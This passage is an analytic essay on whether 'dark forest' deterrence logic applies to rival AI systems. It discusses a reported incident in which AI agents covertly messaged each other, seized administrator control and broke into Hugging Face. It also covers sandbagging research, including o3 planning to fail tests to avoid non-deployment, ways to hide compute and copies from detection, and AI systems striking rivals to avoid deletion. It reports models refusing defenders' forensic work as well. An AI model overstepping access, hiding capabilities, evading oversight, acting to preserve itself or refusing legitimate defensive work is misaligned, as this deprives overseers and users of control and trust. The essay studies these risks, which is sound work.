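| What the agents did | Act | First noticed | Understood by those able to respond | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other in Artifactory | from 12 May | about 26 May | after 6 July | 5 August |
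| Took administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | by 5 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (source) |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | 19 July | 19 July | 20 July | by 5 August |

Staff often noticed the agents' activity quickly but took longer to understand it. On 27 June, a day after the agents took control of Artifactory, a security tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to the hacking test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Eight days later, after the agents had overloaded and crashed Artifactory, responders realised that the agents had administrator control. Those in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message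 board or see why it mattered. Verification delay lasts until somebody who can act understands what has happened, so an early alert may do little to shorten it.

Outsiders wait longer to learn what AI systems have done. The message board became public at a security conference on 5 August, 85 days after the first message. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an independent analysis that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report also described how, on 26 May, three months before the independent analysis was published, agents doing unrelated work had used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A competitor that didn't trust OpenAI's word would have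 had to wait for the independent analysis, which covered only one week.

Some of the delay had fixable causes. Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because their safety rules did not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran an openly available Chinese model on its own computers and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The intrusion had also spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

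These dates are a biased sample of verification delays because they come only from incidents that people discovered. The delay for an undiscovered incident is still growing. The agents also left many traces, and a system that deliberately concealed its capabilities would take longer to check. The dates do show that delays of days to months are realistic on Earth, even when the agents run on their developer's own computers.

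### What a rival can gain in days or months

Replacing signal time with verification delay in the formula gives the following growth factors. The last column assumes a doubling time of one month, in case AI progress becomes much faster.

| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.006 | 1.02 |
| 9 days | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| 1 month | 1.19 | 2 |
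| 3 months | 1.7 | 8 |
| 1 year | 8 | about 4,100 |
| 8.5 years (Proxima) | 47 million | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems nine days before OpenAI connected them with the attack. In nine days, a rival that doubles every four months grows by about 5%. A stronger system could safely ignore that, and so could a roughly equal one unless a few per cent would decide a fight. A three-month delay is more serious, because a system that doubled its capability every month could go from an eighth of another's strength to equality before an outsider had a reliable account of what it was doing. How suddenly a rival on Earth appears to grow therefore depends on both its growth rate and the delay in disclosure, and a long delay could undo much of the advantage of sharing a planet.

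A rival on Earth would have to double 25 times in nine days, or about once every eight and a half hours, to match what a neighbour at Proxima could gain in 8.5 years. Nothing in the 2026 readings is close to this rate. Even tenfold growth in nine days would require doubling in less than three days.

But a system can also gain power by taking over computers, without becoming more capable. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs one such case from OpenAI's conference talk. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in a single container, an isolated compartment on one machine, to administrator control of several of Hugging Face's clusters. A doubling time of months can't be used to predict a jump like that, and a nine-day delay is more than sixteen times as long as the jump took.

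The gains can also outlast the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

This is the best case for the premise of sudden growth on Earth. But Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, so the agents did not keep what they had taken there. Controlling one company's clusters also gives an attacker far less power than it would need to disarm every rival. An attacker would have to take enough, and keep it long enough, to change who would win. The more it takes, the more people are likely to notice.

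### Delay and the threat of retaliation

Delay also weakens deterrence, and Ou's repeated game, in which each side answers any strike by striking in every later round, shows how much delay restraint can survive. Let w be the value of a round in which both sides hold back, g the value of striking while the other holds back, and p the value of a round in which both strike. If δ is what the next round is worth compared with the present one, holding back for ever is worth w/(1 − δ). Striking now is worth g once, and p in every round after that, for a total of g + δp/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

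δ ≥ (g − w)/(g − p).

A round lasts as long as it takes to learn of a strike and answer it. With a delay of τ and a yearly discount rate of r, δ is e^(−rτ), and the condition becomes

rτ ≤ ln((g − p)/(g − w)).

Suppose the payoffs are 3 for striking a restrained neighbour, 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual striking. The right-hand side is then ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 5% a year, restraint can hold with delays of up to about 14 years. Proxima, with a delay of 8.5 years, is within that limit, and so is Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Ou accepts that near neighbours could keep the peace in this way. Interstellar delay alone therefore doesn't rule out deterrence, at least for reasonably patient civilizations.

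Civilisations around nearby stars are close enough for patience to work, but too far apart to keep track of each other's strength, so sudden growth is a bigger obstacle for them than delay. The condition for restraint assumes that every round has the same payoffs, but the payoffs would change if a neighbour became millions of times stronger by the next round. That neighbour might be able to win outright, in which case the threat of endless mutual strikes would do little to deter it.

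At a discount rate of 5% a year, a nine-day delay on Earth gives an rτ of about 0.001, more than 500 times below the limit. But an AI system may discount the future far more steeply because its developer may soon replace it. If retirement is equally likely at any time and is one year away on average, the system's effective discount rate is about 105% a year. The longest delay it can tolerate then falls to about eight months, still far longer than nine days. If retirement is two weeks away on average, the system can tolerate a delay of only about ten days.

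The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from what Hugging Face called "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The threat of retaliation next week won't deter an agent that will exist for only a few hours, unless the agent cares what happens to its developer or to later copies of itself. Deterrence is therefore less reliable among AI systems than the short delays on Earth would suggest.

Even if the delay is very short, the threat of retaliation works only if the victim survives to retaliate. The victim, or somebody acting for it, must also find out who struck. Whether a strike can destroy a rival that exists in many copies is a separate question.

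### When exchanges are too fast

Shorter delays can make peace easier, but they can also leave the people in charge too little time to think. Two automated defence systems might each treat the other's reaction as an attack and strike back several times before anyone has read the first alert. Mediating or finding out that an alarm was false takes hours or days.

A quick response to the Hugging Face attack could easily have misread it. The agents had worked partly through a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, so an automatic counterattack on the apparent source could have hit a bystander. The agents were also not trying to do damage. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that whenever the agent gave the cloud system a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation. Hugging Face could see this in its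 logs afterwards, but an automatic system reacting within seconds might well have mistaken the commands for the start of a destructive attack.

In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, the physicists Reiss and Feng (2025) describe an extreme version of the same problem. They imagine a civilization living on ships that travel so close to the speed of light that one year aboard corresponds to 10,000 years outside. To people on such a ship, humanity would seem to go from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about a year. A capability that doubled every four months outside would double every 18 minutes by the ship's clock.

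The ships would also be easy to destroy. A 100-kilogram object in a ship's path would hit it with about the energy of the Chicxulub asteroid impact, which helped kill off the dinosaurs. Reiss and Feng conclude that the sudden appearance of enemies gives such a civilization a strong reason to hide, and perhaps to have automatic defences ready. They mention preemptive probes as another possibility.

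Humans who supervise much faster AI systems are in a similar position to the people on the ship. Two rival AI systems may not be, because they can keep up with each other if they run at comparable speeds. Fast exchanges are therefore most dangerous when humans are supposed to approve each step, or when the rivals exclude humans for being too slow.

According to the growth table, a rival grows by 0.6% during a day's pause for a human decision. That matters little if the only fear is that the rival will grow stronger over the coming months. During an intrusion, a day's delay is dangerous, because the agents needed only 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. It would make sense to automate containment, such as cutting connections and cancelling credentials, and to leave retaliation to people. But a system likely to lose its ability to retaliate within minutes would have reason to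 automate retaliation too. Speed is therefore more dangerous when a victim can't expect to survive the first attack.

### Rivals that leave Earth

Rivals that moved far apart would lose the protection of Earth's short delays. Moving to the Moon would make little difference, since a signal gets there and back in under three seconds and people can make the trip in a few days. Mars is about 3 to 22 light minutes away, so a rival would still have almost no time to grow while a signal travelled, but the journey takes around seven months and good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months.

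If the only trustworthy way to check on a rival were to send an inspector, the rival could grow by a factor of about 3.4 during a seven-month trip to Mars. An inspector who had just missed a launch opportunity would arrive after 33 months, when the rival could have grown by a factor of about 300. Inspectors or instruments already on Mars could report within minutes, so the delay depends more on what the two sides have agreed to allow than on the distance.

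*Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023) presents Forrest Landry's argument that the separation between Earth and a Mars colony would end in war. Landry expects the two cultures to drift apart because they can't communicate freely enough. Their technologies would then diverge too, until neither planet could keep track of what weapons the other might have. Each would know only that the other could destroy it without warning, and one of them would "for sure" strike first.

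A commenter called Larks objected that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, and that Australians showed no desire to attack Britain. Larks added that people on Mars could watch the same evening news as people on Earth, study there and come home, and receive weapons inspectors. Landry replied that the old empires changed slowly and lacked the weapons to wipe each other out. He argued that the length of the delay matters less than how much changes during it, and he expects small differences to become huge over hundreds or thousands of years.

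That reply is sound and makes the same point as the growth formula, but it isn't enough to establish Landry's conclusion. Even thousands of years of divergence are dangerous only if the two planets fail to keep track of each other, and with signals that take minutes, they could correct mistakes about each other many times a day. Another commenter, Daniel Eth, noted that the planet with better technology might simply watch the other, and that a first-strike advantage is debatable. Landry's certainty also conflicts with Ou's result that restraint can be stable even when strikes usually work.

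Landry's strongest argument, which has little to do with delay, is that Earth and Mars would lack the kind of shared interest in survival that fear of a nuclear winter creates on Earth. Either planet could ruin the other without ruining itself. Two AI systems on separate planets, each with its own power stations and chip factories, would be in the same position.

The novel's premises would apply almost fully to a rival at another star. A report from an inspector or instrument at Proxima would take at least 4.25 years to reach Earth, and no agreement could shorten that. But the rival would first have to travel to the star and build up an industry there, and until it left Earth, the others could watch it and perhaps stop it. If they expected to lose track of it after the launch, they would be most tempted to strike beforehand, while everyone was still on Earth.

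## What a rival AI can and cannot hide

The premise of invisibility, that an agent can hide if it wants to, is doubtful even in space. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) points out that space is mostly transparent, so a hunter can build a large telescope or send probes instead of waiting for its prey to broadcast. Smith roughly estimates that seeing a centimetre-wide object from ten light years away would take a telescope array as wide as Saturn's orbit, but huge structures and machines that release a lot of energy would be far easier to spot.

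Andrews reports similar doubts among astronomers in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, a National Geographic article last updated in October 2025. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for alien signals, says nobody has ever thought of turning off Earth's radars for safety. A civilization might also try to hide and do it badly. Everyone in it would have to keep quiet, since one group that sent a greeting would reveal the rest.

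These critics show that an inhabited planet is detectable, but somebody still has to point a good enough instrument at the right star after the signal has arrived. Earth has been sending out radio signals for roughly a century, so they have spread about 100 light years through a galaxy about 100,000 light years across, reaching about four millionths of the area of its disc. Earth's oxygen-rich air has been visible for hundreds of millions of years, but it is a sign of life, not technology.

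Smith's harder objection to the novel is that if civilizations hide by never building anything large enough to see, it is unclear who could exterminate the others. AI rivals face the same conflict between power and concealment, because a powerful system needs a lot of hardware and electricity.

Changkun Ou's hiding condition depends on how much hiding lowers the chance of detection. Switching off a planet's radios does little to hide it if any good telescope would find it. For an AI system on Earth, the effect of hiding depends on whether the system is trying to conceal its existence, location, abilities or intentions. People often know one of these without the others. Millions may use a company's model while few know which buildings it runs in, and outsiders may have no idea what the next version can do. An attacker needs to know a rival's location to disable it, but the reason to attack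 comes from the rival's abilities and intentions. Learning a rival's intentions requires a different kind of evidence from learning the other three.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an enormous number of specialised chips. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the site has to remove. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, finds and measures these sites mostly from public sources.

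Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find AI data centres. A search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. If that gives only a county, staff look through satellite images for freshly cleared land and large new buildings. They found a group of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. While looking for one of Meta's sites, Epoch also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

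Observers can also use the cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much computing goes on inside. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans from above and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch's own analysis suggests its figure for the power of a site's computers is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

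Backup generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need a permit, and local governments in the US often post the applications online, some with blueprints. A site that burns gas instead of using the grid also needs a permit for its turbines. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch combined turbine permits with land-use maps and images of cooling equipment. Epoch's map includes xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which started up on power from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

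Buying the chips leaves records as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate which countries AI chips end up in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a preprint on enforcing international AI agreements, reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. An investigator would still have to ask those companies where the chips are.

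In December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest may be missing for reasons other than secrecy, since Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 MW. But many of the sites it has found belong to companies that announced them, so its success is weaker evidence that it could find a site somebody wanted to keep secret. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as companies pack chips more densely.

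### How much can stay hidden

The physical signs get weaker as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The table's counts of data centres come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
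| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undisguised data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, detection quickly becomes much harder. The boundary rests on one study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

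Deliberate concealment makes larger hidden sites possible. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. They note that some aircraft carriers have reactors of about that size, so a government might be able to generate the electricity in secret. Everyone who built, supplied and ran the site would also have to keep quiet. Dividing the project among many small sites would make each one harder to detect, but Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that an extremely scattered network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

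Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much hardware can get past a government trying to stop it. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled hardware left no such evidence. Tracing individual shipments is harder still. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or fewer than 500 chips at around $30,000 each.

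Smugglers only have to hide where the chips went, but anyone running 660,000 H100s in one place would have to hide a site that uses more than 800 MW. It would be among the most conspicuous sites in the world.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much a determined government could hide. It proposes that the United States and China agree to locate all existing AI chips and move them to sites that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects the two countries to find 98.5% of the chips. A commenter on *Plan A*, the group's list of topics for further research, quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group says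 it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

These estimates cover how much could stay hidden, but a covert project would also have to stay hidden long enough to finish. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research until their capability soars. If the project had a 5% chance of discovery each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, but only an 11% chance if the yearly risk were 20%. A covert project could therefore be fairly safe in any given year and still be unlikely to finish. Meanwhile, without an agreement to hold them back, its visible rivals would be growing much faster.

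### Running a copy in secret

A rival that already has a trained model's weights doesn't need a site large enough for training to run it. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figure for power draw, a server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, less than a ten-thousandth of what 100,000 of the chips would use. The largest models may need several such servers for each copy, but even those would show no sign that a satellite could detect.

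A copy of a rival AI can run on rented machines in a building that everyone already knows about. Epoch says it sometimes can't tell who is using a data centre, or how much of it they are using, because AI companies' arrangements with the owners are often secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which suppliers check who their customers are. Even a large buyer's ownership can be unclear. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, yet C4ADS can say only that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

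A company that rents machines to a hidden copy of an AI can detect it more easily than a satellite can, because the company can see the payments, the processor load and the network traffic. If the copy runs on hijacked machines, their owner can still see the load and the traffic. Hugging Face, for example, noticed its intruders within days. The owner of the hardware is therefore the most likely to find a hidden copy. A rival elsewhere might learn nothing unless the owner told it or it broke in to look.

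Small copies of an AI can go unnoticed, so no agent can know that its list of the others is complete. The United States and China could find every site capable of training a frontier model and still miss a copy on a few rented servers. But a copy that small would have a tiny fraction of a large visible rival's computing power, so it could run fewer instances of itself and do less work in the same time. To catch up, it would have to rent, buy or steal many more machines, which would generate more bills and alerts and give more people a reason to investigate.

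The minimum size of a dangerous copy will probably shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, and that newer chips fit more computing into less space. Training methods that need less communication between machines also make it easier to split the work across several sites. A site too small to be dangerous today could become dangerous without getting any larger, so dangerous systems may become easier to conceal.

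### What a rival can do

A satellite image can show roughly how many chips a site holds, but not what the model running on them can do. The chip count is still informative, since a company with a thousand chips is unlikely to train the world's strongest model, but two sites of the same size could run systems of very different ability. Somebody has to test the model to find out more, and outsiders can't test one that its developer hasn't released.

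A model that recognises a test could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

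A model that can recognise a test when asked might not notice one unprompted, and might not act on it if it did. But at least one model has acted on a reason to do badly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 happened to read in a document that a model would not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some of the questions wrong on purpose. This single example from an artificial situation shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

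*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) tested whether examiners could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. The second team had more success recovering the hidden ability. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

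The models in this experiment underperformed because people had trained them to, and a system that underperformed for its own reasons might be easier or harder to expose. The result still suggests that a system may be able to hide an ability from rivals much more easily than from its own developer, at least if the developer looks for it. The developer has the weights, so it can train the model further to see what it can do. A rival without the weights has to rely on the model's public behavior, leaks, or results that the developer publishes.

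### When hiding pays

Ou's condition, that hiding must prevent more loss than it causes, applies separately to hiding a rival AI's existence and hiding its capability. Let M again be the loss from destruction. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery adds 5 percentage points to the rival's risk of destruction, and that hiding causes a total loss of 0.01M, including lost trade and cooperation.

A rival that runs a large site is certain to be found if it operates openly. If it tries to conceal its existence, suppose the chance is still 90%. Hiding then saves

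(1.0 − 0.9) × 0.05M = 0.005M,

which is only half of what it costs. The rival should not bother.

Now suppose that the same rival is open about its existence but conceals what it can do. Others would discover its abilities with probability 0.9 if it let them test it freely, and 0.3 if it didn't. The saving is

(0.9 − 0.3) × 0.05M = 0.03M,

or three times the cost, so hiding its capability pays.

With these values, hiding is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of detection by more than 20 percentage points. A copy on a few rented servers could well achieve that, so the result for large sites doesn't extend to small copies. But a copy that has to stay small gives up most of the computing power it could otherwise use. If that raised the total loss from hiding above 0.05M, hiding would not be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of detection from 100% to zero.

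The assumption that discovery adds danger is more reliable when rivals discover that a system exists than when they discover how capable it is. In Ou's simulation, non-hostile civilizations struck most of the much weaker ones they found but none that were larger. If AI rivals behaved the same way, a strong system would be safer once the others knew its strength, and it would have no reason to hide it. A weak system would have reason to hide its capability to avoid looking like an easy target, as would a growing one that others might attack before it became too strong.

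Hiding capability also makes other agents more afraid. In the earlier example, a peaceful neighbour with fairly predictable growth had at most about a 5% chance of becoming dangerous. If secrecy doubled the standard deviation of that growth, this limit would rise to about 19%. Including a 5% chance that the neighbour is already hostile, the upper limit on the base threat would rise from 9.5% to 23%. The strike threshold is 20% when strikes succeed 80% of the time and have almost no downside. Secrecy could therefore turn stable restraint into a situation where everyone strikes, if agents assume that any neighbour able to destroy them will do so.

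A rival that conceals its abilities has to count this fear as part of its own risk. Suppose that being known to exist, but with unknown abilities, adds 4 percentage points to its chance of destruction. If others then discover its abilities, that adds only 1 more point instead of 5, so hiding them prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.01M, or 0.006M. That is less than the 0.01M the rival gives up by hiding them, so it would do better to let others see what it can do.

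The dark-forest logic of staying silent therefore applies only partly on Earth. Small copies may be able to hide completely for as long as they stay small. Operators of large systems can't expect to hide that the systems exist, or to hide where they run for long, but they often have good reason to conceal what the systems can do. They lose that reason if rivals become frightened enough of the hidden capabilities.

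## Whether rivals can read each other's intentions

When Luo Ji explains his theory to Shi Qiang, the policeman who once guarded him, he says that the chain of suspicion pushes civilizations to eliminate each other whether they are benevolent or malicious, as SuperSummary relates. He does not expect the chain to get very far on Earth. People there belong to one species, have similar cultures, depend on the same ecosystem and live close together, so talking can settle their suspicions after a step or two. In space the chain can grow much longer, and a battle may be over before talking can work.

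Discover likewise traces the distrust in the novel to distance and to differences in biology and society. Rival AI systems on Earth would be close together, and they might share something like a culture, since developers train them on much the same human writing. An episode in the novel suggests that closeness and a shared culture might not be enough to prevent distrust.

### The battle between the human ships

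After an alien probe destroys Earth's fleet, five human warships escape into deep space. They call themselves Starship Earth and plan to found a new society. The crews share a species, culture and military training, and their ships are close enough for them to talk. But they don't have enough supplies for everyone. As Zhang describes it, each commander realizes that attacking the others would improve his own ship's chances of survival, and that the others may have realized the same.

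Zhang Beihai, the officer controlling the ship *Natural Selection*, has just released the second safety lock on his hydrogen bombs when the alarm sounds for incoming missiles. He dies seconds before he would have attacked. According to LitCharts' *Battle of Darkness Term Analysis*, the victors take fuel and spare parts from the emptied ships, and something similar happens to another group of ships on the far side of the solar system.

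This battle requires a deadly shortage, no way out, and weapons that kill a crew but leave its supplies usable. Strangeness and distance between the ships can't explain it. Their distance from Earth matters because it leaves them nowhere to refuel and no way home, whereas a ship short of fuel could go to a port if one were within reach. If the ships had enough fuel for everyone, none would gain by destroying another.

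A small change to Changkun Ou's model shows why a shortage is so dangerous. In the original, a civilization that knows its neighbor won't attack always does better to wait. Now suppose that a ship will die of shortage with probability s unless it captures another ship's supplies. Let q again be the probability that a strike succeeds, and ignore the strike's other costs. A ship that is certain nobody will attack it has a risk of death of s if it waits. If it strikes, it dies only if the strike fails and then either the return strike or the shortage kills it, which has a probability of

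(1 − q)[q + (1 − q)s].

Striking is safer when this is less than s, which simplifies to

s > (1 − q)/(2 − q).

With q = 0.95, a ship should attack a neighbor it knows to be harmless if its own risk of dying from shortage is above about 5%. With q = 0.7, the threshold is 23%. Reading the neighbor's intentions perfectly would not prevent such an attack. A neighbor in the same position would have the same reason to strike, so neither would stay harmless for long.

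Liu invented the battle, so it can show only that the reasoning is consistent. It still counts against Luo Ji's explanation of peace on Earth, because the ships meet most of the conditions he lists and fight anyway.

A shortage is usually less deadly for an AI system than for a crew that runs out of air. A system without enough chips runs slowly or stops, and somebody can restart it later from its stored weights. It may also be able to rent more computers or wait for new ones. Its situation is much closer to that of the ships if it expects its developer to delete it and believes it could prevent this by seizing a rival's computers. Then s is close to 1, and the system has reason to attack however friendly the rival is.

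### How alike AI models are

Astronomers doubt that every alien civilization would reach the same fearful conclusion. Andrews quotes the astrophysicist and folklorist Moiya McTier, who points out that even cultures on Earth don't all behave that way. AI models may well be less varied than human cultures, because their developers use similar designs and overlapping training data, and some train new models on the output of older ones.

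*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and designs.

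Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. When the models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. That is a bad sign for any plan in which one AI system assesses whether another is trustworthy, because it might be too generous to a rival that thinks as it does.

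Models are also alike in how they answer questions without a right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different companies' models often gave strikingly similar replies. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

None of this research tested models as rivals. Two models that choose the same wrong answer on an exam might still decide differently about an attack, particularly if their owners gave them different instructions and information. Still, the studies make it plausible that one AI system could predict another much better than Luo Ji could predict an alien.

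### A predictable rival can still be dangerous

A system could estimate what a similar rival will do by asking what it would do in the rival's place. The estimate may be accurate, but it may lead the system to expect a strike. Similarity made matters worse for the human ships, because each commander could follow the others' reasoning to the decision to attack. In Ou's model, too, agents who are all alike have the same strike threshold, so either all of them strike out of fear or none do.

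There is an argument that very similar rivals should hold back. Two exact copies in exactly the same position will make the same choice, so either both strike or both wait, and both prefer waiting. The argument can be extended to rivals that are only similar. Let m be the probability that the rival makes the same choice. An agent that waits is then attacked with probability 1 − m, so its risk of destruction is (1 − m)q. If it strikes first, its risk is (1 − q)q, as before. Waiting is safer when

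m > q.

If strikes succeed 95% of the time, the rivals would have to make the same choice in more than 95% of such cases. Agreement on 60% of wrong exam answers is a different measure, but it gives little reason to expect the rivals' choices to match that often.

The argument also requires an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of the rival's choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational. An agent that treats the rival's choice as already fixed will conclude that its own restraint can't cause the rival to hold back, and for that agent both peace and war remain possible.

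Programs that can read each other's code have a firmer basis for cooperation. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes a program that cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither can gain by changing its code if the other program's code stays the same. The paper describes this degree of transparency and commitment as beyond current systems.

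Even identical models can have conflicting goals. If two opposing armies ran copies of the same model, each copy would understand the other extremely well but have no reason to spare it. Shared goals reduce conflict when they concern the state of the world, such as curing a disease, because it doesn't matter to either system which one succeeds. But if each system aims to control the same computers itself, their shared aim makes them enemies.

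Similar models may also misread events in the same way. If both tend to mistake a network failure for the start of an attack, one outage could alarm them both. A less similar pair would be more likely to include one that recognized the outage and waited.

### Why talk is not enough

The aliens in Liu's novel can easily read each other. LitCharts' *Communication, Cooperation, and Fear Theme Analysis* explains that these aliens, the Trisolarans, broadcast their thoughts directly to whoever they speak to, whereas humans can think one thing and say another. AI models that write out their reasoning can be partly read in a similar way. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote down its plan to get chemistry questions wrong. But a developer can usually see much more of this reasoning than a rival can, and a model may leave out what matters.

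Rivals would mostly have to judge each other's intentions by what they say. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and isn't bound by. Ou assumes that all messages between civilizations are cheap talk and reveal nothing about the sender's intentions.

A message is informative only if one kind of sender is more likely to send it. Suppose 90% of peaceful systems would send a certain signal, but only 10% of hostile ones would. A listener who starts with a 10% suspicion should then lower it to

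(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9),

or about 1.2%. A signal doesn't have to be perfect to bring the estimated threat well below the strike threshold.

Ou's assumption that talk is useless is probably too strong. Dam cites a 2004 paper by the economists Baliga and Sjöström about two countries deciding whether to buy new weapons. Each would prefer that neither did, but will buy them if it expects the other to. There is a small chance that a country wants the weapons whatever the other does, and under some conditions this makes an arms race certain. But if the chance is small enough, letting the countries talk first creates an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely. Talk can therefore help when most rivals are only afraid. But it helps much less against a rival that intends to attack, and buying weapons leaves more time to reconsider than launching a strike does.

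### When a costly signal works

A costly signal is an action that a peaceful agent can afford and a hostile one can't, or at least wouldn't choose. Dam also cites a 1997 paper in which the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states which only want security can generally find ways to show it. Let c be what an agent loses by sending the signal and b what it gains if others believe it. The signal separates peaceful senders from hostile ones when

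c < b for a peaceful agent, and c > b for a hostile one.

If the signal is too cheap, hostile agents will send it too. If it is too expensive, nobody will.

An AI system on Earth, or the company that runs it, could shut down half its computers and let a third party verify that they stay off. Whether this works depends on what the computers are for. The following figures are invented, with the system's destruction counted as a loss of 100.

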